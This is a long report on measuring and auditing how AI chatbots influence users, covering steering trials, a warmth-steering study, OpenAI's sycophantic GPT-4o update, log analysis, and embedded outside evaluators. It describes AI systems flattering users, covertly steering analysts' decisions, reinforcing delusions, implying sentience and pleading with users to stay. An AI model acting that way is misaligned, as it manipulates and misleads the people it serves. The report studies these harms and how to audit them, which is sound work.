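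KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with an analyst who had already chosen a side, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This does not show that the rest were unaware of where their reasons came from, because an analyst defending a method will normally explain its merits, not say who suggested it. Most also remembered their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went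 along.

Analysts who went along with the agent were not obviously wrong either, since both options were defensible and the agent gave honest reasons. The problem is that it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so the analysts usually heard only one side.

The agent had a weaker effect on whether analysts' final recommendation was to expand or close the service. The coin flip for that decision moved recommendations by 17 percentage points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold). With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect.

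The earlier decisions may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the four options that the coin assigned to the agent were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or close, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Researchers should repeat this with more people before relying on the figure, but the mechanism is plausible. An assistant that helps a borrower compare two loans could make the six-year loan look better just by suggesting a comparison of monthly payments rather than total interest. An auditor who checked only the assistant's final recommendation might miss this influence.

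The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Early registration stops researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the analysis that gives the most impressive result. The delay hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which is large and simple to calculate. The delay would be more worrying if the borderline result on recommendations had come out just under the limit.

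**Fewer serious errors.** Analysts who used the agent also seem to have done better work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. However, the comparison group was 11 analysts who had chosen to work without AI, so the percentages represent about three flawed analyses out of 50 and six out of 11. People who decline to use AI may differ from those who accept it in skill, motivation or familiarity with the software.

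In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The more expert participants often completed less because they stopped to check the agent's work. The study did not assign participants to delegate, so it does not prove that delegation caused the errors, but it suggests that an agent could improve the average analysis while making its heaviest users careless.

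If agents do reduce errors, their influence on judgement will be harder to notice. A manager who checks an analysis for mistakes will find fewer, and choosing yield per hectare would not count as one. Analyses may also lean the same way across organisations. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten organisations that each hired an analyst might believe they had ten independent opinions when most of them came from one model.

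Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. The trial tested neither idea, but it would be easy to test them with the same method, for example by giving some analysts an agent that asks first and seeing whether the 72-point effect shrinks.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Researchers can't tell from a single session whether someone becomes attached to a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the main one, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 different people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

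The researchers varied how far the AI tried to build a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, simulates emotions, talks about experiences it has supposedly had and shows a personal interest in the user. The team could have asked for this in the system prompt, but a user can undo such an instruction by asking the chatbot to behave more like a tool. Instead, they changed the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that it calculates as it processes text. From thousands of paired replies, one warm and one distant, they learned a pattern that makes the model more relationship-seeking, called a steering vector. They then added a chosen amount of it:

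*adjusted activity = original activity + λ × steering vector*

When λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer and negative values make it colder. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with λ ranging from −1 to +1. Participants were also randomly assigned to talk about either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use an AI that either did or did not remember previous conversations.

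After the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because participants slowly tired of the warmer versions and came to like the colder ones more. They never found the warmer versions more helpful.

Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Ratings averaged 6 points higher for the warmer versions. They rose over the month for every version, but faster for the warmer ones. Interest in future AI companionship was also almost 6 points higher among people who had used a warmer version. A single session had no clear effect on that interest.

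Kirk and colleagues describe a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less, which psychologists associate with dependence. About 23% of individual participants showed it. The researchers estimate that one extra person would develop the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

The word "dependence" can make these results sound worse than they are. A person fits the pattern if their ratings merely move in opposite directions, and the changes were modest. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the AI and a regular source of paid work. The only behavioural test gave a less clear result. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but on average they were not significantly more likely to do so with the warm versions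 than with the cold ones.

The trial also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing. A month with a warm AI made no detectable difference to any of the combined scores. People who talked about their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. But they did no worse than people who had only one session, while those who discussed policy did better. This suggests that the gap reflects a benefit from discussing policy more than harm from discussing emotions, though the comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly divided between the two trials.

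Engagement and attachment peaked at λ = +0.5, and the most relationship-seeking version put people off, which may be the most useful finding for auditors. When the team scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the typical 2025 release was at about +0.28, not far below the peak. An auditor who tested only an extreme version of a companion app might conclude that users dislike warmth, and miss the more moderate version that affects them most.

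Some beliefs also changed, although nobody had told the AI to argue for them. After a month with a warm version, participants were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. The researchers found no clear change in this belief after a single session. An audit limited to persuasion on a chosen topic could have missed this effect.

Warmth alone may not have caused these effects. In preliminary tests, the model's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% to 89% as it became warmer, though these figures come from the strongest settings, which went slightly beyond the range in the trial. Participants may have become attached partly because the AI agreed with them. Memory mostly made no difference, even though participants could easily tell whether the AI remembered them.

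### What each kind of trial can show

A hidden-goal trial suits an auditor who already suspects something specific, such as an instruction to promote six-year loans. To show that the instruction harmed anyone, the auditor must also know which loan was better for each customer. Sabour's team solved this problem by designing a best option in advance. That is possible for a loan, because the interest can be calculated, but much harder for a vote.

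Assigning the agent's side by coin flip avoids that problem because it does not require a right answer. It also does not require a neutral chatbot, which may not exist, because it compares people whose agents took opposite sides. The method is therefore well suited to politics and professional judgement. However, it measures how easily people follow a leaning and does not show whether the product has one. Anthropic needed separate runs without an assigned side to learn that its agent had strong preferences of its own. The coin flip also does not show whether people would have decided better alone, a question that the comparison with 11 volunteers could not answer reliably.

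Using either method once would reveal little about the companion app that begs users not to leave. A first session would probably show that users find it engaging, just as users preferred the warmer versions of Llama. Developers who train on ratings from short conversations have the same problem. A month-long trial could compare the app with and without the pleas, measuring users' sleep, time with friends and wish to keep using it.

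Such trials are expensive. Kirk's team paid participants £12 an hour plus bonuses, so 2,000 people doing 20 ten-minute sessions would cost about £80,000 in basic pay. Participants also drop out, and if those who dislike the app leave first, the results will overstate how much users like it. In Kirk's trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the final session, and dropout did not depend on which version people had.

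Paying people to return also hides whether they would have come back by choice, which an app developer can observe directly. A month-long trial with volunteers is therefore better at showing how regular use affects people than at showing whether warmth makes them regular users.

### Consent, debriefing and the ban on real harm

Participants should know what they are agreeing to, but people who know that an AI will try to push them towards a risky fund may behave differently. Researchers therefore usually describe the study in general terms beforehand and explain the deception afterwards. The DeepMind participants thought they were testing a real investment or health platform, or helping real non-profits. The researchers prohibited them from leaving the browser window so that they could not look up the organisations. At the end, everyone saw a video and a written explanation and had to complete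 a quiz on them.

A quiz can confirm that people understood they had been misled, but not that their opinions returned to where they started. Psychologists have found that false impressions can survive a clear correction. Researchers could check for this by asking for the same 0–100 rating again after the debriefing, which would add less than a minute to the study. This would be especially useful in policy trials, because they concern real issues even when the petition is fictitious.

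Participants in the month-long trial needed protection during the study as well as after it. Kirk's team gave them a button that ended a conversation and alerted the researchers, and they used it only for technical problems. The team also debriefed them weekly and gave them a long explanation at the end, with advice on relationships with AI. About 93% of participants said they had enjoyed taking part.

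Even so, the trial probably affected some of them. Around 800 people used a warm version, so the estimate of one in 23 implies that about 35 of them developed the pattern of wanting more and liking less because of the experiment. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the others. These effects seem mild enough to justify the research, given how many people already use chatbots for company, although researchers testing whether chatbots cause attachment cannot promise that no participant will become attached.

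Outside reviewers help decide what is acceptable. The AI Security Institute and a University of Oxford ethics committee reviewed Kirk's trials. DeepMind was testing its own product and used its own review board, though independent academics chaired it.

Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, citing the commission whose 1979 Belmont Report set out basic principles for research on people in the United States, so the DeepMind participants risked only a small bonus. But the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, and no ethics committee should approve a trial designed to cause such harm. A regulator would have to use results from trials with £1 stakes to argue that a system could cause someone to lose a pension, and a company's lawyers would dispute each step of that argument.

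Researchers can narrow the gap by removing a suspected harm instead of adding one. People who use the pleading app are already exposed to the pleas, so researchers could turn the pleas off for a randomly chosen half of them and measure the effect without exposing anyone to more manipulation than before. The same approach would work with a bank that agreed to remove the sales instructions for some customers. However, the company must cooperate, and changing a companion's personality can itself upset people who are attached to it.

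Testing a less manipulative chatbot might also be the safest way to study vulnerable users. Participants in both the DeepMind trials and the month-long trial came from the general public, and Kirk and colleagues warn that recent mental health crises among users point to risks that their average results do not show. It would be unethical to expose people in crisis to more manipulation, but it may be acceptable to give them a chatbot that manipulates less.

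### Other countries and other products

The differences between India, the UK and the US are the clearest reason not to generalise from one trial, but the participants and the task also matter. The analysts in the Anthropic trial worked with synthetic data in a field they did not know. An agronomist with 20 years at the cooperative might have challenged the agent. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, but a group of 50 is too small to settle the question, and expertise in statistics is different from knowledge of the farms.

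Models differ too. Kirk's team needed an open model so they could alter its internal activity, and the one they used is far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Gemini's behaviour in the health studies may have depended on safeguards that another developer would not include. The product built around a model also matters. A companion app can send notifications at midnight, and a bank's chatbot carries the bank's authority, but none of these trials included either feature.

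The broad findings are more likely to transfer than the numbers. People followed the models' hidden leanings in all three trials that tested for this, despite different models, tasks and kinds of participant, although the size of the effect varied greatly and the results in health were inconsistent. It would be surprising if a loan chatbot had no such influence. Only a trial of that chatbot could show whether it sways 3% of customers or 30%, and the trial would need to use the bank's own instructions, real loan terms and customers from the country where it operates.

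## Monitoring influence after release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. The update had done well in most of the company's tests, including one with real users. Testing before release is still essential, but some kinds of influence become visible only when many people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

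### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated GPT‑4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had combined several changes that it hoped would make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent information. One change rewarded the model in training for replies like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

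Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, along with safety tests, mainly for ways a malicious user could cause harm. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

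Some OpenAI staff who had talked with the model warned that it felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over its staff's doubts and released the update.

The A/B test measured the wrong outcome. It tracked whether users approved of the responses and whether they came back. Flattery can increase both, so the figures could rise whether the update was helping users or exploiting them. Chai's developers had the same problem when they measured how long conversations lasted.

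A sycophancy test might well have caught this update before release, but OpenAI was also missing problems in the versions people were already using. The late-March model it restored was sycophantic too, as its chief executive acknowledged. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Users complained about the April update within days because the flattery was absurd, such as telling one user that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. People are much less likely to complain about a chatbot that slowly convinces them they have made a great discovery.

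OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It added sycophancy tests, gave more weight to its staff's impressions, planned early trials with volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI also began to look for signs of distress among its users. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. These estimates do not show how many of those users ChatGPT had made worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. The commercial pressure remained. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff received a memo in October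 2025 with a goal of raising daily users by 5%.

### Analysing 1.5 million conversations

Companies can look for harmful influence by analysing their logs, the stored records of what users and the chatbot wrote. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this with about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. The team came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine someone's judgement:

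- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could lead the user to a false belief, for example by confirming that the government is watching them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user relies on the chatbot to decide what is right or wrong, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a decision or action that ought to reflect their own values, such as what to write to a partner.

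Suppose a user tells Claude that her boyfriend takes hours to answer messages, and asks whether he is manipulating her. Claude says he is, calls him toxic and writes a break-up message, which she says she will send. The analysis would process her conversation in four steps.

1. **Screening.** A small, cheap model discards conversations that are unlikely to matter, such as requests for help with code. It kept 110,233 of the 1.5 million, and would probably keep this one.
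2. **Rating.** A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates the conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. It also rates four circumstances that could make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, attachment, dependence and vulnerability.
3. **Description.** The same model writes a short account of what the user and the chatbot did.
4. **Grouping.** Software groups similar accounts, and a model summarises each group using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

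The researchers would then learn that some users ask for verdicts on their partners and get confident ones, but they would not see what this woman wrote. Anthropic says its analysis tool, Clio, gives employees no access to raw conversations, and that each published pattern must cover a sufficiently diverse set of users. To check ratings by hand, the team used conversations that people had shared by clicking a feedback button.

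According to Anthropic's summary, roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion, and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Personal subjects were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

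Claude seldom made things up in these conversations. Most often it agreed too readily with what the user already believed, especially about other people's thoughts and motives. Users usually asked for a verdict or a script and rarely objected to the response. Counting manipulative cues would miss some of this.

**Users' ratings.** Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, often shown by regret over a message Claude had drafted. But it was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. People who rate conversations may not be typical, but these results are a strong reason not to use approval as evidence that influence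 is harmless.

The word "potential" matters because Sharma and colleagues could not tell from the logs whether the boyfriend really was manipulative. If he was, Claude gave the woman an accurate belief. She may have decided to leave him before she opened the app, and she may be glad or sorry a month later. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they would learn of any regret only if she returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. They found signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and they think these figures are probably underestimates.

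Logs also don't show what users would have believed or done without the AI. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a later analysis of about 38,000 conversations, acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom users would have asked instead.

But the later study shows that logs can reveal where sycophancy is most common. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not. Anthropic used these patterns to write training scenarios, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Other things changed between the two models, so the new scenarios may not explain all of the improvement.

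### When most alarms are false

When a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) is used to detect something rare, most of the conversations it flags can be flagged by mistake, even if it sorts almost all conversations correctly.

Suppose that 1 in 6,000 conversations really does contain severe action distortion. Among 1.5 million conversations, there are 250 such cases. A classifier with 90% sensitivity finds 90% of them, or 225. If it also has 99.9% specificity, it correctly clears 99.9% of the other conversations but wrongly flags the remaining 0.1%, which is about 1,500. The share of flags that are correct is therefore:

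*225 ÷ (225 + 1,500) ≈ 13%*

A company that counted every flag as a real case would report a rate of about 1 in 870, seven times the true figure. The same classifier's flags would be more reliable for more common problems, with about 41% correct at a true rate of 1 in 1,300 and 94% at 1 in 60.

Anthropic's system must produce fewer false alarms than this, because it flagged only about 1 in 6,000 conversations for severe action distortion. However, this does not show how many of the roughly 250 flags were correct. To check the system, one person rated 50 conversations in all seven categories. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

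That is good enough to compare conversations about relationships with those about software, but it leaves the severe rates uncertain. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential for action distortion. If Opus 4.5 had mistakenly rated 2% of the moderate ones as severe, those mistakes could account for all the severe cases. The screening step led to an undercount by removing about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say that their rates are not precise estimates.

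The obvious remedy is for people to read the flagged conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users, Moore, Anthis and colleagues did this for the most sensitive messages. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages their classifier had flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

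Reading the flagged conversations removes false alarms but does not find missed cases. In the 1-in-6,000 example, the 25 cases the classifier missed would be scattered among nearly 1.5 million other conversations. Reading the flagged conversations also exposes some of the most private conversations on the service to a stranger, which Clio is designed to prevent. Checking only conversations that users have agreed to share is a reasonable compromise, although the classifier may make different mistakes on the rest.

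False alarms matter less when a company compares the number of flags from week to week. If weekly flags rose from 1,725 to 2,400 after an update, with similar users and the same classifier, the company would have good reason to investigate, even if most of the flags were wrong.

### Other ways to find out

Four other methods can supply some of what logs lack.

| Method | What it can reveal | Who can run it | Cost in privacy |
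|---|---|---|---|
| Log analysis | How the chatbot and its users behave in ordinary use | The company, or outsiders it admits | Software reads many people's conversations |
| Experiment in the live product | What a change to the chatbot causes | The company | Little new data, but users may not know they are taking part |
| Donated conversations | How a serious case developed over months | Researchers who can find donors | High, for donors and for the people they mention |
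| Test accounts | How the finished product treats a particular kind of user | Almost anyone | Very low |
| Follow-up surveys | What people did later and how they feel about it | The company, or researchers who recruit users | Moderate, but high if linked to conversations |

**Experiments in the live product** are the best way to establish cause, provided the company measures something better than approval. For example, Anthropic could give a random half of its users a version of Claude that, when a user complains about her boyfriend, asks about his side of the story before judging him. A month later, it could ask users in both groups whether they were happy with what they had decided. A company could also leave a random group on an old version for several months to look for dependence that builds up slowly. Large companies have enough users to detect small effects that a laboratory trial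 would miss.

Outsiders cannot run such an experiment without the company's help, though a deployer such as a bank can run its own on its customers. Consent is a problem in either case. Few users would object to a test of two button colours, but many would object if they learned that a company had tested which version of its product made them lonelier. Companies should ask for volunteers when an experiment could plausibly harm someone.

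**Donated conversations** cover a much longer period. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some through a support organisation that first removed identifying details. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking. More than a fifth of the chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average.

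This does not show whether romance prolonged the conversations or whether people who were already absorbed became romantic. The sample also cannot show how common such cases are, since people came forward because something had gone wrong. It is still valuable because it contains cases that are mostly missing from general samples. *DelusionEval* (2026) similarly argues that existing collections of ordinary chats do not capture the long conversations of vulnerable users. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases, which would include people who never contact a researcher. Donated logs also raise a privacy problem, because they may describe a donor's partner or children, who have not consented.

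**Test accounts** let outsiders examine the product as customers receive it, with any hidden instructions in place. A researcher opens an account, poses as a particular kind of user and records the replies. In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. Testers therefore need to keep using some accounts for weeks.

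Test accounts are also good at catching sudden changes. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update to ChatGPT prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle, but an outsider who had asked ChatGPT to assess the same ten bad business ideas every day would probably have noticed the difference at once. However, test accounts don't measure the effect on real people, and a company that recognised the accounts could treat them better. Testers must also pose as susceptible users, because a chatbot may treat such users differently.

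Researchers can use **follow-up surveys** to learn what happened after a conversation ended. Anthropic plans to interview people after they receive guidance from Claude, which could reveal whether the woman sent the message and whether she regrets it. Comparing her answers with the conversation would make them more informative, but would also intrude more on her privacy. Anthropic says it may combine interview answers with summaries of a person's use of Claude.

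Surveys are weaker at establishing cause. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Surveys can also miss people who do not realise that a chatbot misled them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) partly avoids this problem by including second-hand accounts among its 185 reports. The written answers are private, which protects the people involved but makes the findings harder for others to check.

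A survey is most useful as the final step of a live experiment, because random assignment lets researchers identify what caused differences in people's answers.

### Is monitoring influence a form of surveillance?

To find out whether a companion app makes lonely people dependent, somebody has to work out which users are lonely. A company that can identify these users can also exploit them. A bank that labelled customers as anxious about their children, supposedly to protect those customers, could pass the labels to the people who write its sales prompt. The labels could also interest advertisers, hackers or the police. Someone who expects a company to analyse what they say about an abusive partner may not mention the abuse.

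The objection still applies even though companies already store these conversations, because a searchable list of people in crisis is more dangerous than a million unread transcripts.

Auditors can often study the chatbot instead of the user. Software can check replies for flattery or false claims, discard any link to an account and report only totals. Such checks would have detected the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, but detecting dependence requires following one person's behaviour over several months. Anthropic says that its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and that studying users over time could improve them. OpenAI has introduced summaries that help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only gradually, so far only for self-harm and violence towards others. Both approaches require a company to keep more information about individual users.

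Publishing only totals and summaries does not remove the privacy risk either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a copy of Clio on invented medical chats and found that its summaries could still reveal private details. Anthropic acknowledged this risk and is working to reduce it. The researchers argue that only formal privacy guarantees, which mathematically limit what anyone can learn about one person, would be enough.

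Monitoring is much easier to justify when the company uses the results to correct its chatbot than when it uses them to intervene with individual users. Some error in a total can be tolerable, but wrongly flagging a person may lead to a frightening phone call or a locked account. If a company alerted the families of everyone the classifier flagged in the 1-in-6,000 example, it would be wrong about seven of every eight people.

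Companies should start with test accounts and volunteers, which can reveal a good deal without examining anyone's conversations against their will. Analysing everyone's logs is justifiable for a chatbot with millions of users, as long as the company keeps the labels it produces away from sales and advertising staff and deletes them afterwards. Tracking particular people over time should require their consent, except perhaps where someone's life is in immediate danger. Some lonely users will refuse, which will weaken the evidence about dependence.

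## Who would audit, and what a result would trigger

Outsiders usually need a company's permission to read its chatbot's logs or run experiments on its users. An auditor of influence therefore needs access that does not depend on the company's permission. It also needs the skill to run experiments on people, and few candidates have both.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
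| The developer or deployer itself | None | Complete | High at large developers, low at a typical bank |
| Contracted evaluators | Partial, since the company can end the contract | Whatever the contract allows | High for testing models, less proven for trials with people |
| Government institutes | Independent of the company, but not of ministers | Voluntary unless a law compels it | High at the best institutes |
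| Accredited audit firms | Partial, since the client usually pays | Good where the law requires an audit | High for checking records, low for behavioural experiments |
| Academics | High, unless the company funds them | Usually poor | High for trials with people |

Self-audits are cheap, and large developers have more data than anyone else. But access to data is not enough. OpenAI had that access and still released an update that flattered users in April 2025.

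Academics lack the access that companies have. Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot to test covert persuasion, and Moore and colleagues relied on conversations donated by 19 people. The UK AI Security Institute has helped to run a month-long trial of attachment to chatbots, so it has the skill. However, the British government set it up as a research body, without the power to demand a company's logs.

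### What social media taught

Belli describes how social media companies withdrew the goodwill that researchers often relied on. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ended academics' free access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring activity on Facebook and Instagram.

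Losing access would harm research on chatbots more than research on social media. Researchers can still collect public posts without a platform's help, but only the user and the company can see a private chatbot conversation.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a platform that receives recommendations has a month to set out its response. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, most of them written by large accounting and consulting firms.

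DSA audits are a useful precedent for requiring companies to open their records, but a weaker precedent for measuring influence. Because the DSA sets no measure of influence, an auditor can approve a platform's process for assessing risks without learning whether its feed changed anyone's behaviour. A law on influence audits would have to specify what the auditor must measure.

Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers a right to data, including internal data, for studying risks to society. The process for requesting internal data opened only in October 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms came under the Act. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A right of access evidently needs deadlines and penalties to work. Article 40 also covers only very large platforms and search engines, so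 it would not help a researcher studying a bank's chatbot.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and can use Anthropic's internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

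These terms are better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied on a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to block the review but did not do so, and it redacted nothing.

Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. An influence audit on the same terms might report that a chatbot steers borrowers but leave out the instruction that makes it do so.

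OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access is much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

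**Influence on users is barely within the scope of these programmes.** *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models in training. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its six evaluators will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was about AI speeding up AI research.

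The partial exception is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and other misbehaviour in its models. The review could show whether the tests for manipulation work well, but it will not measure how ChatGPT affects its users.

Some of Transluce's terms would suit an influence audit. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Other terms are less suitable, since OpenAI must approve the staff and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally.

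The narrow focus is understandable, because Altman made the promise after OpenAI's systems had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends starting with the monitoring of internal AI agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would be just as useful for auditing influence, because chatbots change so often.

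Another difficulty is who pays the auditor. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is nevertheless paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that it says pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

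Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent either. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This last objection is the most serious, because METR could keep people with close friends at Anthropic off the team, but an evaluator that can lose its access will always have a reason to soften its criticism.

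A regulator could choose the auditor for influence audits and pay it from a levy on AI companies. An audit firm could check the records while academics or a government institute ran the trials.

### What the European Commission can do

The Commission has powers that contracted evaluators lack. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access to the model, which can include the source code.

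The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the rules, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation.

The Commission could in principle appoint experts to run persuasion trials on a new model, but it is not required to. Belli points out that routine testing under the AI Act still relies mainly on self-assessment, so the company chooses the method and defines the harmful behaviour. The EU's Code of Practice does ask developers to use independent evaluators, with exceptions.

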